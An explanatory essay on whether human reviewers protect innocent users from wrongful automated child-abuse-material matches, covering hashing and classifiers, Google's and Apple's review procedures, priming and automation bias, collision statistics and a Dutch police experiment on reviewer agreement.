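# Human review of automated content matches: does a second look protect innocent users?

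## What happens between a machine match and a decision about a person?

Companies that store or carry people's pictures, videos and messages search them for material that the law or their own rules forbid. Software does most of the searching because there is too much for people to check. A program flags an upload if it matches a list of items that somebody has already judged forbidden, or if the program estimates from the content itself that it belongs to a forbidden category. At many companies, a person called a reviewer then decides whether the flag is right before the company closes an account or sends the user's details to the authorities. This check is meant to protect innocent users by catching wrongful flags, which are flags on items that are not forbidden.

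Matching is most common for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. American law requires a company that becomes aware of such material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit whose CyberTipline passes reports on to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. At the largest firms, software starts nearly all of these reports. According to *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026), automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content that Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025.

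Suppose a parent's phone backs up a photograph of a toddler in a paddling pool. The service computes a code from the file and looks it up in a list, and a trained model may also score the picture. If either step produces a flag, a reviewer may look at it. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the company removes the picture, reports it to NCMEC and often closes the account. NCMEC forwards the report to the police, and an officer decides whether to investigate. The parent can appeal to the company. People exercise judgement at four points: when somebody adds an item to the list, when a reviewer checks the flag, when NCMEC or the police check the report, and when the company hears the appeal.

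### Three kinds of detection

The simplest test uses an exact hash, a short code that a standard function computes from every bit of a file. *Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026) gives MD5 and SHA-256 as examples. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and lists abuse imagery. An MD5 code has 32 characters, each standing for four binary digits, which allows $2^{128}$ or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ different codes. Changing one pixel changes the code. Two unrelated files could share a code, but if codes are evenly distributed and nobody deliberately makes two files share one, checking a trillion uploads against a list of 12 million entries would produce about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ accidental matches.

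American courts have accepted much rougher estimates of the odds of a chance match. *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, cites several, from "less than one in one billion" in a handbook for judges to one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 in a state agency's manual. Either figure is low enough to set chance matches aside. With exact hashes, the risk to an innocent user is that a file was wrongly added to the list, so that a correct match still produces a wrongful flag.

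Exact hashes are easy to evade, because cropping or resaving a picture gives it a new code. A perceptual hash avoids this problem because it is computed from how the picture looks, so altered copies still match. The software typically measures the distance between two codes and treats anything within a set limit as a match. A larger limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, so the typical mistake is a chance resemblance. Microsoft developed the best-known tool, PhotoDNA, with Dartmouth College in 2009. *Annual transparency report 2025*, from the child-safety industry body Tech Coalition, found that 37 of 57 surveyed companies used PhotoDNA.

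The reassuring odds that courts cite are for exact hashes, but people sometimes apply them to "hash matching" in general. Google's own description makes this mistake easy. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, wrote that when two hashes match, the company considers the content "the same or closely similar". An exact hash cannot detect close similarity, so some of Google's matching is presumably perceptual, and the one-in-a-billion figures do not apply to it.

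The paddling-pool photograph should pass both tests, since nobody has seen it before, but the third method, a classifier, could still flag it. A classifier is a model trained on examples that estimates whether a new item belongs to the forbidden category. Its typical mistake is to misread a scene, taking bare skin and a small child for abuse. Jasper, then Google's vice-president for trust and safety operations, wrote that the company designed its systems to recognise a child playing in the bathtub or backyard and leave such pictures alone, but she gave no error rate. In the Tech Coalition survey, the number of companies using classifiers on images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, though the coalition's membership also grew.

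### A list entry is an earlier verdict

Every code on a hash list stands for a decision that somebody made about a picture. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before its hash joins the list that the centre shares with companies. In describing this process, NCMEC does not say whether the second and third analysts know the first one's answer. The list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025 and went to 78 companies. Google takes hashes from NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation and others and, according to Jasper, checks each one again before using it. Lists also have less formal sources. Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* explains that company databases can include material that the platforms identified themselves, and that 18 of the coalition's members keep internal lists of hashes or keywords.

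Reviewers' decisions on classifier flags feed these lists too. Tech Coalition's *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) Identification and Reporting for U.S. Based Companies* (2022) describes how a classifier flags a new picture, a specialist confirms it, and the company gives it a hash so that automatic matching can find it again. Google's *What is CSAM?* presents the same process as a benefit, which it is when the specialist is right. But if the specialist was wrong about the paddling pool, and the parent sends the same file to a grandmother who uses the same service, the file will be an exact match with "known" material. The entry looks as reliable as any other on the list, even though it began as a model's guess about a scene.

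The best-documented failure of this kind involved a cartoon of three police officers beating someone, not child abuse material. A Facebook user in Colombia posted it in September 2020. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's banks, which are its hash lists for many kinds of forbidden content. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that a human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank and that automatic matching had then removed it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board asked for a trigger that sends such entries back for review. Meta's later response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, reports early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find bad entries.

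### Who looks at the flag

Testimony in the Brillhart case makes Google's procedure for CSAM unusually well documented. Brillhart was not wrongly flagged, as agents found 100 abuse videos and images on a memory card in his bedroom. According to Newsom, Google first compares the hash of a suspicious file with those in an internal repository. The repository holds hashes of files that Google's reviewers have judged to be CSAM, each with an industry category such as B1, for a pubescent minor in an overt sex act. If the hash matches, Google sends the file, its hash and the category to NCMEC without anyone looking at the file again. If it does not match, an employee examines the file. If the employee judges it to be CSAM, they may add its hash to the repository, and Google sends NCMEC the same three items.

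Reviewers therefore take a fresh look only at files without a match. This makes sense, since new files carry the most doubt and repeatedly viewing abuse images harms reviewers. But roughly 90% of the imagery that Google reported in 2022 matched material it already knew. If all of that material took the route Newsom describes, reviewers looked at only about a tenth of the reported imagery afresh, and for the rest, they had checked a copy once, earlier, in somebody else's account.

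Jasper gave a different impression in 2022 when she wrote that reviewers "play a critical role to confirm hash matches". She may have meant spot checks, or the vetting of hashes before they enter the system. The court's account is more specific and rests on sworn testimony. It also fits Google's current policy, in which the company promises human review of "all newly identified CSAM" before it acts but makes no such promise for known material.

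Yahoo, which reported Brillhart independently, had a person view each of 241 files before sending them on. In 2022, the Tech Coalition found "significant variation" among companies. Some reported hash matches automatically, while others sent them to moderators. Classifier flags and user reports generally went to a person.

After Google identifies CSAM, it may review the rest of the account, including surrounding content and metadata. It may then issue an educational warning, restrict access to some products or close the account. In the first half of 2022, Google sent NCMEC over a million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts.

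### NCMEC, the police and the appeal

Analysts at NCMEC label reported files with the type of content and the apparent age of the children. They labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. Software then recognises the same images in later reports and applies the analysts' original labels. This spares staff from seeing the same abuse again, but it also repeats any error. Many reports get no individual attention from staff. In 2022, according to the Tech Coalition, NCMEC automatically forwarded nearly all reports about users outside the United States because there were so many. Such users accounted for 77% of reports in 2025.

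Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people in industry, policing and civil society, found that companies often leave the "File Viewed by Company" box on the reporting form unticked. NCMEC then cannot legally open the file, and the police may need a warrant, though American appeals courts disagree on whether one is required. In those cases, a police officer may be the first person to look at the user's copy of the picture.

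That officer already knows the answer that a computer and a company employee have given. Katrina Lee, the Fort Myers officer who received the Brillhart reports, testified that she understood a hash match to mean that "historically, a person had reviewed" a file with the same hash and found it to be apparent CSAM. She opened all the files and agreed. Her conclusion was correct, though her review was not blind, and federal agents used it to obtain search warrants.

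The last human judgement comes on appeal. Google reviews CSAM-related appeals up to twice, accepts more information the second time, and closes any further appeals. The appeal reviewer examines the account's data knowing that the company has already acted against the account's owner.

### What the reviewer knows

How much a reviewer knows before looking at the content depends largely on what the review software displays. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, offers a review tool called Coop, which platforms already use in production. According to its manual, *Manual Review & Enforcement*, a reviewer who opens an ordinary job sees who reported the item and why, how many reports there are, the user's account, other content from the same user, and any comments from colleagues. To save work, Coop never gives the same job to two moderators, which also rules out a routine second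 opinion.

Suspected CSAM goes to a separate queue, so reviewers know what is suspected before they look at the content. For each job, Coop gathers all the media ever associated with the user. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* describes a hash match to reviewers as "a strong, reliable signal". The reviewer then sorts the items to be reported into four categories, A1 to B2, all of which describe a sexualised minor. Coop blurs images by default to protect staff, and the reviewer hovers over an image to see it clearly.

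General moderation tools often show reviewers the machine's assessment directly. Moderation API (2026) puts the recommended action, a severity score and the rule behind them at the top of each item. Stream shows a confidence score from 0 to 100 for images and videos, along with the user's previous violations. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes a list of reports that shows a priority score and counts of past strikes and suspensions. Some of this context helps a reviewer judge correctly, but a strike count records earlier verdicts and contains no information about what is in the picture.

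A hash match can cause both automation bias and priming, because it comes from a machine and rests on a colleague's earlier verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Priming occurs when a reviewer knows, before looking at the content, what the machine or a colleague concluded, and this affects the reviewer's judgement. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A colleague's comment can prime a reviewer with no machine involved. A reviewer can also show automation bias without priming, by finding the paddling-pool picture harmless but confirming the flag because the system is usually right.

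Reviewers also make ordinary mistakes. They misjudge the age of a young-looking adult, take a medical photograph for a sexual one, or press the wrong key late in a shift. They would make these mistakes even under blind review, where they cannot see earlier verdicts. Giving a flag some weight is not a mistake if flags of that type are nearly always right. Comparing reviewers who know about the flags with equally skilled reviewers who don't can separate the effect of the flag from ordinary error. Suppose 1,000 innocent photographs are all wrongly flagged, and reviewers who don't know about the flags judge 30 of them illegal, while those who do know judge 80 illegal. Ordinary error accounts for 30 of those wrongful confirmations, and knowledge of the flag for a net 50 more. Nobody could tell from any one of the 80 files whether ordinary error or the flag caused the wrong decision.

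## How much protection can a human check add?

Suppose a service checks 100 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its matching software flags 900 of the illegal images and about 100 innocent ones, or one in a million. Each of those innocent images belongs to a different person. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real rates vary between services and kinds of detection.

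If the company acted on every flag, it would report 100 innocent people. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent images brings that down to 2. One who wrongly confirms 20% leaves 20. One who always agrees with the software leaves all 100, although the company could still truthfully announce that a person had looked at every image. In general:

$$\text{wrongful confirmations} = \text{wrongful flags} \times P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{innocent and flagged})$$

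The last term is the chance that the reviewer confirms an image, given that it is innocent and the software has flagged it. This equals the reviewer's ordinary error rate, meaning how often they would call a randomly chosen innocent picture illegal, only if the software and the reviewer err independently. In that case, the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent image that the software flagged than any other innocent image. If that holds and the reviewer's ordinary error rate is 1 in 1,000, the product is a tenth of a victim per 100 million images, an error rate of one in a billion.

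### Why flagged images are harder

Most photo libraries consist of dinners, dogs and screenshots, which nobody would mistake for abuse and a classifier rarely flags. It is more likely to flag innocent pictures such as a toddler in a paddling pool, a medical photograph or a young-looking adult, which people also misjudge. So even a reviewer who doesn't know which images were flagged will make more mistakes on flagged innocent images than on random ones. For example, the error rate might be 2% instead of 0.1%.

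Priming adds more errors, because a reviewer who knows about the flag might confirm 20% of the same hard pictures. In the example, resemblance raises the number of victims from 0.1 to 2, and priming raises it to 20. Blind review can undo only the priming, so 2 victims remain because their pictures are still hard to judge.

How much a wrongly flagged picture resembles abuse depends on where the flag came from. The resemblance is probably strongest when the hash list is wrong, because somebody has usually looked at that picture and judged it illegal. There can be no resemblance at all when two perceptual hashes match by chance. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer ran Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, over 1.43 million pictures from the ImageNet research collection. He found two pairs of plainly different pictures with the same code, one of a nail and a snow ski and the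 other of a hatchet and a nematode worm. A human check should work best against this kind of mistake, because any reviewer who looks at a picture of a nail would reject the flag.

Extra reviewers also add less protection when they tend to make mistakes on the same images. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 2% of innocent flagged images, and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly confirm 0.04% of them. Suppose instead that 2 of every 100 innocent images look so much like abuse that every reviewer confirms them, and no reviewer confirms the other 98. Each reviewer's error rate is still 2%, but adding a second or a tenth reviewer leaves the same 2 images wrongly confirmed, even under blind review. Real sets of images presumably lie between these extremes.

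### Seeing the difference and setting the bar

A single error rate mixes up how well a reviewer can tell illegal images from innocent ones with how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates the two. In its standard form, each image gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Impressions from innocent images follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those from illegal images follow an equally wide curve centred on $d'$ (read "d-prime"). A larger $d'$ means less overlap and better discrimination. The reviewer confirms whenever the impression is stronger than a bar, $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then:

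$$P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{innocent}) = 1 - \Phi(c), \qquad P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{illegal}) = 1 - \Phi(c - d')$$

Take a reviewer with $d' = 3$. With the bar at 2.05, they confirm 2% of innocent images and 83% of illegal ones. If they lower it to 0.84, they confirm 20% and 98%. Their eyesight and training are the same in both cases. Applied to the 1,000 flagged images, this gives:

| Reviewer | Innocent images confirmed, of 100 | Illegal images confirmed, of 900 | Odds that a confirmed image is illegal |
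|---|---|---|---|
| High bar | 2 | 745 | about 370 to 1 |
| Low bar | 20 | 886 | about 44 to 1 |
| Always agrees | 100 | 900 | 9 to 1 |

Knowing that an image was flagged could lower reviewers' bar for confirming it. It could also make them look less carefully, which reduces $d'$. If $d'$ fell from 3 to 2 and reviewers still confirmed 83% of illegal images, they would confirm about 15% of innocent ones instead of 2%. An experiment that uses only innocent images cannot separate the two effects, because both increase wrongful confirmations. The distinction matters to a company trying to fix the problem, because telling reviewers to be stricter raises the bar but doesn't make them look more carefully.

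### When agreeing with the machine is reasonable

Some deference to the flag is simply good reasoning. In the example, flags are right 9 times in 10, so the odds before anyone looks are 9 to 1 that the image is illegal. Suppose the reviewer looks and gets an impression that innocent images produce three times as often as illegal ones. That is evidence of 3 to 1 against the flag. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

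$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{3}{1}$$

The reviewer thinks the picture looks innocent, and should still believe with 75% probability that it is illegal.

A reviewer with $d' = 3$ trying only to make as few mistakes as possible would set a low bar, confirming about 22 of the 100 innocent images and missing about 12 illegal ones, for 34 mistakes in all. The reviewer with the high bar makes 157 mistakes, nearly all of them missed illegal images. The high bar spares about 20 innocent people but misses about 143 more illegal images, so it is better only if confirming an innocent image is at least about 7 times as bad as missing an illegal one. Given what a report to the police can do to a person, many people might accept that ratio. But the company has to make that judgement about harm and explain it to its reviewers, because a reviewer told only to be accurate would set the low bar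 and protect fewer innocent users.

Deference is also reasonable only if the figure of 9 in 10 applies to the picture on the screen. That figure depends on the base rate, the share of illegal images among all those the software examines. If only 10 of the 100 million images were illegal, the same software would find 9 of them and still flag about 100 innocent ones, so most flags would be wrong. The figure can also be right on average but wrong for one kind of picture. Suppose private family snapshots account for 10 of the 900 correct flags and 40 of the 100 wrongful ones. The odds that a flagged snapshot is illegal are then 1 to 4 before the reviewer looks at it, and the same doubtful impression lowers them to 1 to 12. A reviewer who relies on the overall average will think the paddling-pool picture is probably illegal when it is very probably innocent.

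The worst error happens after the review, when an officer treats the machine flag and the human confirmation as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the reviewer confirms a match at odds of 3 to 1. An officer who multiplies these by the flag's odds of 9 to 1 gets 27 to 1, or 96% certainty. The correct odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%, because the reviewer's verdict already takes the flag into account. The reviewer added only evidence of innocence, which lowered the odds from 9 to 1. If the company also adds the picture's hash to its list, the next reviewer will see the picture as a match with known material, and the original flag will be counted a third time.

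So a confirmation's value to the next person depends on how the reviewer reached it, which the form doesn't show. Confirmation by a reviewer who always agrees adds no information, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, while confirmation by the high-bar reviewer multiplies them by about 41.

### Apple's promise of one in a trillion

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to search for known CSAM among photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system would have applied several checks in sequence, and Apple gave a figure for their combined result. Apple (2021) described the steps in a security review published shortly after the announcement.

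The user's device would compute a NeuralHash for each photo and compare it with an encrypted hash list stored on the device, but it could not read the result. It would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a reduced copy of the photo, such as a low-resolution version. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches.

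The threshold was built into the encryption. Each matching voucher carried a point on a secret curve, and the key to the reduced copies was hidden in that curve's equation. With too few matches, Apple would learn nothing about the key, just as a single point does not determine the direction of a line. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Apple PSI System* that devices would also send dummy matches, so that Apple could not count the real ones in an account below the threshold.

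Once an account passed the match threshold, Apple's servers would use a second perceptual hash to compare reduced copies of the matched pictures with the list again. If that also matched, a reviewer would look at the copies. If the reviewer confirmed the finding, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC. To guard against wrong list entries, Apple would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied. The second listing adds no protection if one organisation copied the other's entry instead of judging the picture for itself.

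Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. This figure covers only the automated step. Apple's broader assurance in *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), that "system errors or attacks will not result in innocent people being reported", depended on human review. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an outside assessment that Apple published, likewise concluded that review "will ensure" that harmless users do not face police action even after a false alert. Neither document gives an error rate for the reviewers.

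### Checking the arithmetic

Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection and got 3 wrong matches. It then assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times the measured rate. Apple called this margin "two orders of magnitude", but it is closer to one and a half. The assumption is still cautious, because with only 3 errors the true rate for that kind of photograph could plausibly be as high as 9 in 100 million, but hardly one in a million.

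Apple also tested about 500,000 adult pornographic images, which are easily confused with illegal ones, and found no wrong matches. But the sample is too small to support the assumption. If the true rate were six in a million, a test of this size would still find no wrong matches one time in twenty.

Now suppose that wrong matches are independent. An account with $n$ photographs and an error rate of $p$ per photograph expects $\lambda = np$ wrong matches, and the chance of at least 30 is approximately:

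$$P(X \ge 30) \approx e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^{30}}{30!}$$

For 100,000 photographs and a false-match rate of one in a million, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the chance of at least 30 false matches is about $3 \times 10^{-63}$. A threshold of eight matches would have been enough to keep the promise for such an account. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. In *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, on his security blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla called this "fairly reasonable" for chance errors and noted that one could work backwards to the library size Apple assumed. That size is about six million photographs.

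At Apple's assumed error rate, a new parent who took 50 pictures a day would have a chance below $10^{-84}$ of passing Apple's threshold in a year, if the errors are independent. In Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples*, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis had earlier calculated a 6% chance for such a parent. She had to guess the inputs, and chose a threshold of 10 and an error rate of 1 in 2,858.

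### Thirty pictures of one moment

False matches among one person's photos are not independent. A parent photographing a toddler in a paddling pool may well hold down the shutter button and take 40 nearly identical frames. If one frame happens to share its perceptual hash with a listed image, many of the others will too, so a single coincidence can produce thirty matches.

ImageNet gives some idea of how strong this effect is. Dwyer found 595 cases in which files that were not exact copies shared a code. Apart from the two pairs of different pictures, most were resized, cropped, watermarked or otherwise altered copies of the same picture.

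In the extreme case, a burst of at least 30 frames all have the same code. The chance that such a burst produces 30 wrong matches is one in a million at Apple's assumed error rate, which is a million times the promised maximum. At the measured rate it is 3 in 100 million, or 30,000 times the maximum. Dwyer put the number of Apple users at more than 1.5 billion. If each had one such burst, about 1,500 accounts would wrongly pass the threshold at the assumed rate, or 45 at the measured rate. At the promised maximum, the figure would be about one account every 670 years.

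Real bursts are less uniform than this. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 pictures in a public collection of celebrity portraits that should have shared a code with a near-duplicate. NeuralHash missed about 65% of these matches. Such misses make abuse images harder to find, but they protect the parent, because a burst would often need many more than 30 frames to produce 30 matches.

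Apple's engineers knew that duplicates caused trouble. Bhowmick and colleagues describe a user who copies one picture from a USB drive onto two devices. The copies get different identifiers and count twice towards the threshold. They say only that "a mechanism outside of the cryptographic protocol" addresses the issue, without describing the mechanism. If it counted a whole burst as one match, it would remove most of the problem. But nobody outside Apple could verify the figure of one in a trillion without knowing how the mechanism worked.

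### Some kinds of picture collide more often

Lewis raised a related doubt in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*. Apple had not described the 100 million photographs it used for testing, and a hash designed for images in general may not treat every kind of image alike. She also pointed out that the error rate depends on the size of the hash list, which Apple had not disclosed. Doubling the list roughly doubles the chance that an innocent photograph will match something on it. Apple's safety margin therefore allowed the list to grow about 33-fold.

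Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later confirmed the suspicion that some kinds of image produce more wrong matches than others. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it over 202,599 portraits and an equally large set of pictures without people. The pictures without people produced no wrong matches, while the portraits produced 12 between unaltered photographs of visibly different scenes or people. The first came after about 70,000 pictures. If all 96 bits of the code were evenly distributed and independent, it would come after about 280 trillion. But many bits take the same value in most portraits, and some tend to change together, so portraits share a small part of the range of possible codes. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

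The portraits contained one wrong match per 1.7 billion pairs and ImageNet about one per 500 billion (Dwyer's own figure of one per trillion counts every pair twice), so wrong matches were about 300 times as common among the portraits. This is a rough measure of the effect, and a shaky one, because it rests on 12 matches among the portraits and 2 in ImageNet. The portraits are also mostly frontal shots of celebrities, and the researchers compared them with each other because they had no access to a real list of abuse images.

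Even so, this kind of clustering alone would not have broken Apple's promise for an ordinary account. Suppose someone has 100,000 portraits, and each is 300 times as likely to match wrongly as Apple measured. They should expect 0.9 wrong matches, and their chance of reaching 30 is still below $10^{-34}$. The threshold protects users well against a high error rate but poorly against repeated pictures. The greater danger is a burst of portraits, which combines the two. It would have about a 9 in a million chance of a wrong match, and all its frames could match together.

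The second hash was supposed to catch NeuralHash's mistakes. If two hashes each err once in a million and their mistakes are independent, they will err together once in a trillion. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that the second hash helps only if two different pictures that share a NeuralHash are unlikely to share the second hash too. Rescorla guessed that the second hash had a similar structure but used different features, and he suggested that Apple publish figures on how far the two overlapped. If one frame in a burst passes the second hash, its neighbours probably will too, so the second hash does little to offset the lack of independence between frames.

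People can also deliberately make innocent images that match listed ones, and the probability of a chance match doesn't measure that risk. Apple presented the second hash mainly as a defence against such images, with the human reviewer as a further check.

### What Apple's reviewers would have confirmed

In its first description, Apple said it would review each report "to confirm there is a match". Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* pointed out that this phrase could mean several things. Reviewers might check that the reported hash was really on the list, which would reveal a software bug but not a chance match. They might instead compare the picture with the listed one, or decide whether it looked like CSAM.

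The later security review made clear that Apple's reviewers could not compare the matching pictures with the listed images, because Apple did not have those images. They would be "confirming one thing only", that the reduced copies of the matching pictures showed CSAM. This protects an innocent user better than a comparison would, because a reviewer who looks at what the picture shows can catch a wrong list entry, as in the case of the cartoon that Meta removed across its platform, whereas one who only compares the two pictures will confirm the match. Apple also wrote that its staff had to confirm all the matching pictures before it would act against the account, so a single picture of a nail or snow ski among the thirty should have stopped the process.

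Other parts of the design made the reviewer's job harder. A low-resolution copy has less of the detail needed to judge whether someone is 17 or 20, which in signal detection theory means a lower $d'$. Thirty frames from one burst give a reviewer little more evidence than a single frame, whereas thirty different pictures would give plenty. Apple's reviewers would also know that the account had passed the threshold, and could look up how unlikely a mistake was supposed to be.

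A reviewer who believed that promise would have almost no reason to clear anyone. Suppose one account in a million contains 30 listed images. If the software wrongly flags fewer than one account in a trillion, guilty accounts outnumber innocent ones among those flagged by at least a million to one. Even a reviewer whose own evidence favors innocence by 1,000 to 1 should then conclude that the user is guilty, by at least 1,000 to 1. But if bursts raise the rate of wrongful flags to one account in a million, a flagged user is as likely to be innocent as guilty before the review, and the reviewer's own evidence should decide the case. The human check therefore matters only if the promise is wrong, and reviewers who believe the promise would have trouble discovering that.

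Apple said the reviewers were there to guard against technical and human errors earlier in the system. To do that, they must be prepared to think the earlier steps have failed. Yet Apple said it instructed them "to confirm that the visual derivatives are CSAM", using "visual derivatives" to mean the reduced copies. It could just as easily have instructed them to decide whether the copies were CSAM.

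### The end of the plan

Many critics objected to the scanning itself more than to the error rate. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that scanning people's own devices creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, and that such systems can fail, be evaded and be abused. Rescorla doubted that requiring each entry to come from two organisations would keep other material off the list, since two governments could agree to add each other's entries. University researchers who had built a similar system warned against using their own design. They said its shortcomings included wrong matches and the possibility that malicious users could expose innocent ones to scrutiny, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple to Not* (2021).

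Intego's *Apple Announces Expanded Protections for Children* records that Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021. Apple later withdrew the plan. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. Because the planned system never went into service, there is no data on how often Apple's reviewers would have cleared accounts the software had wrongly flagged.

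## Do reviewers of child abuse images judge differently when they see an earlier verdict?

Two reviewers in the Dutch National Police agreed with each other much more often about real abuse images when they could look up their colleagues' earlier verdicts than when they could not. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports this experiment, which was run in May 2025 after interviews with 14 professionals about how their organisations decide what goes on a hash list. The experiment cannot show whether the reviewers also made fewer mistakes, because nobody had an independent record of the right answers.

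### The experiment

The police chose 2,031 images and videos from their own database, covering a range of ages and degrees of severity. A colleague had already classified each item once. Reviewers A and B, who do this work every day, sorted the items into the three categories Dutch police use: CSAM, animal pornography and Other. An innocent user's photograph should be classified as Other, which reviewers use for anything they don't consider criminal, and often for pictures they suspect but can't be sure about.

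In the first phase, both reviewers judged the same 1,000 items. They knew that a colleague had already voted on each item, but they could not see that vote or each other's. In the second phase, they judged 1,031 different items in four rounds, taking turns to vote second and third. The police turned on a normally hidden tab that showed the earlier votes, so the second voter could look up the first voter's verdict and the third voter could look up both earlier verdicts.

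The police software groups near-identical files so that a reviewer can judge them together, but it records every file separately. The results therefore cover 1,140 files in the first phase and 1,373 in the second.

| | Earlier votes hidden | Earlier votes available |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement between A and B | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
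| Cohen's kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

### Working out kappa

Raw agreement makes the reviewers look better than they were, because most of the files were CSAM and both reviewers used that label about four times in five. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The master's thesis behind the paper, Rottier (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gives the counts needed to work it out for the blind phase:

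| | B: CSAM | B: Other | B: animal pornography | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: CSAM | 863 | 54 | 2 | 919 |
| A: Other | 63 | 106 | 0 | 169 |
| A: animal pornography | 1 | 1 | 50 | 52 |
| Total | 927 | 161 | 52 | 1,140 |

The reviewers agreed on 863 + 106 + 50 = 1,019 files, or 89.4%. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two reviewers' totals for each category, add up the results and divide by the square of the number of files:

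$$p_e = \frac{919 \times 927 + 169 \times 161 + 52 \times 52}{1140^2} \approx 0.679$$

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.679}{1 - 0.679} \approx 0.670$$

In the second phase, chance agreement was 72.9%, and the same formula gives 0.893. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

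For innocent users, the row for Other matters more than kappa. A put 169 files in that category, and B called 63 of them (37%) CSAM. B put 161 files there, and A called 54 of them (34%) CSAM. So when one expert declined to call a file CSAM, a second expert working blind called it CSAM more than a third of the time. These files came from police investigations and are probably harder to judge than most phone snapshots, but so are flagged pictures.

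### How much of the rise came from seeing the votes?

Disagreements between A and B fell from 121 files to 40. Access to earlier votes probably explains a good part of the drop, but the two phases also used different files, with a different mix of categories. The reviewers agreed on only 4 images of animal pornography in the first phase and 114 in the second, and those 114 seem to have been easy to classify. If the files that either reviewer put in that category are excluded, kappa for images rises from 0.60 to 0.77 rather than to 0.89.

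For videos, by contrast, kappa understates how much agreement rose when reviewers could see the votes. Agreement went from 91.1% to 99.1%, but kappa hardly changed. Nearly all the videos in the second phase were CSAM, so chance alone would have produced 95% agreement, and just two disagreements were enough to hold kappa down to 0.829.

More worryingly, the reviewers chose Other for about 7% of files in the second phase, down from 14% or 15% in the first. The police may have happened to pick clearer cases for the second phase. Or reviewers who would have chosen Other on their own may have gone along with a colleague's CSAM vote, which is the danger for an innocent user. No file appeared in both phases, so the data fit either explanation.

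Agreement differed slightly with the order of voting. When A voted third and could see B's verdict, the two agreed on 98.0% of files. When B voted third and could see A's, they agreed on 96.2%. If order made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.042). Rottier and colleagues suggest that A was more open to influence. That may be so, but the evidence is 13 disagreements when A voted third and 27 when B did, on different files. The test also treats near-duplicates as separate decisions. Scaling the counts down to the 1,031 items that the reviewers judged raises p to about 0.08.

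The reviewers didn't copy every verdict they could see. In 76 files (5.5%), A and B agreed with each other but not with the original colleague's vote. A and B disagreed with each other on another 40 files, so the three people were not unanimous on 8.4% of files. One reviewer said afterwards of colleagues' votes, "if I can't defend that in court, I won't follow". The same reviewers also admitted that they looked up colleagues' answers in doubtful cases and trusted people they knew more than they trusted newcomers.

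### More agreement can mean more mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10 of 100 innocent pictures. If their errors are independent, they will both wrongly confirm 1 picture and disagree about 18, so they agree on 82. If the second reviewer instead copies the first, they agree on all 100 and kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, reaches its maximum, but the number of innocent pictures with two confirmations rises from 1 to 10.

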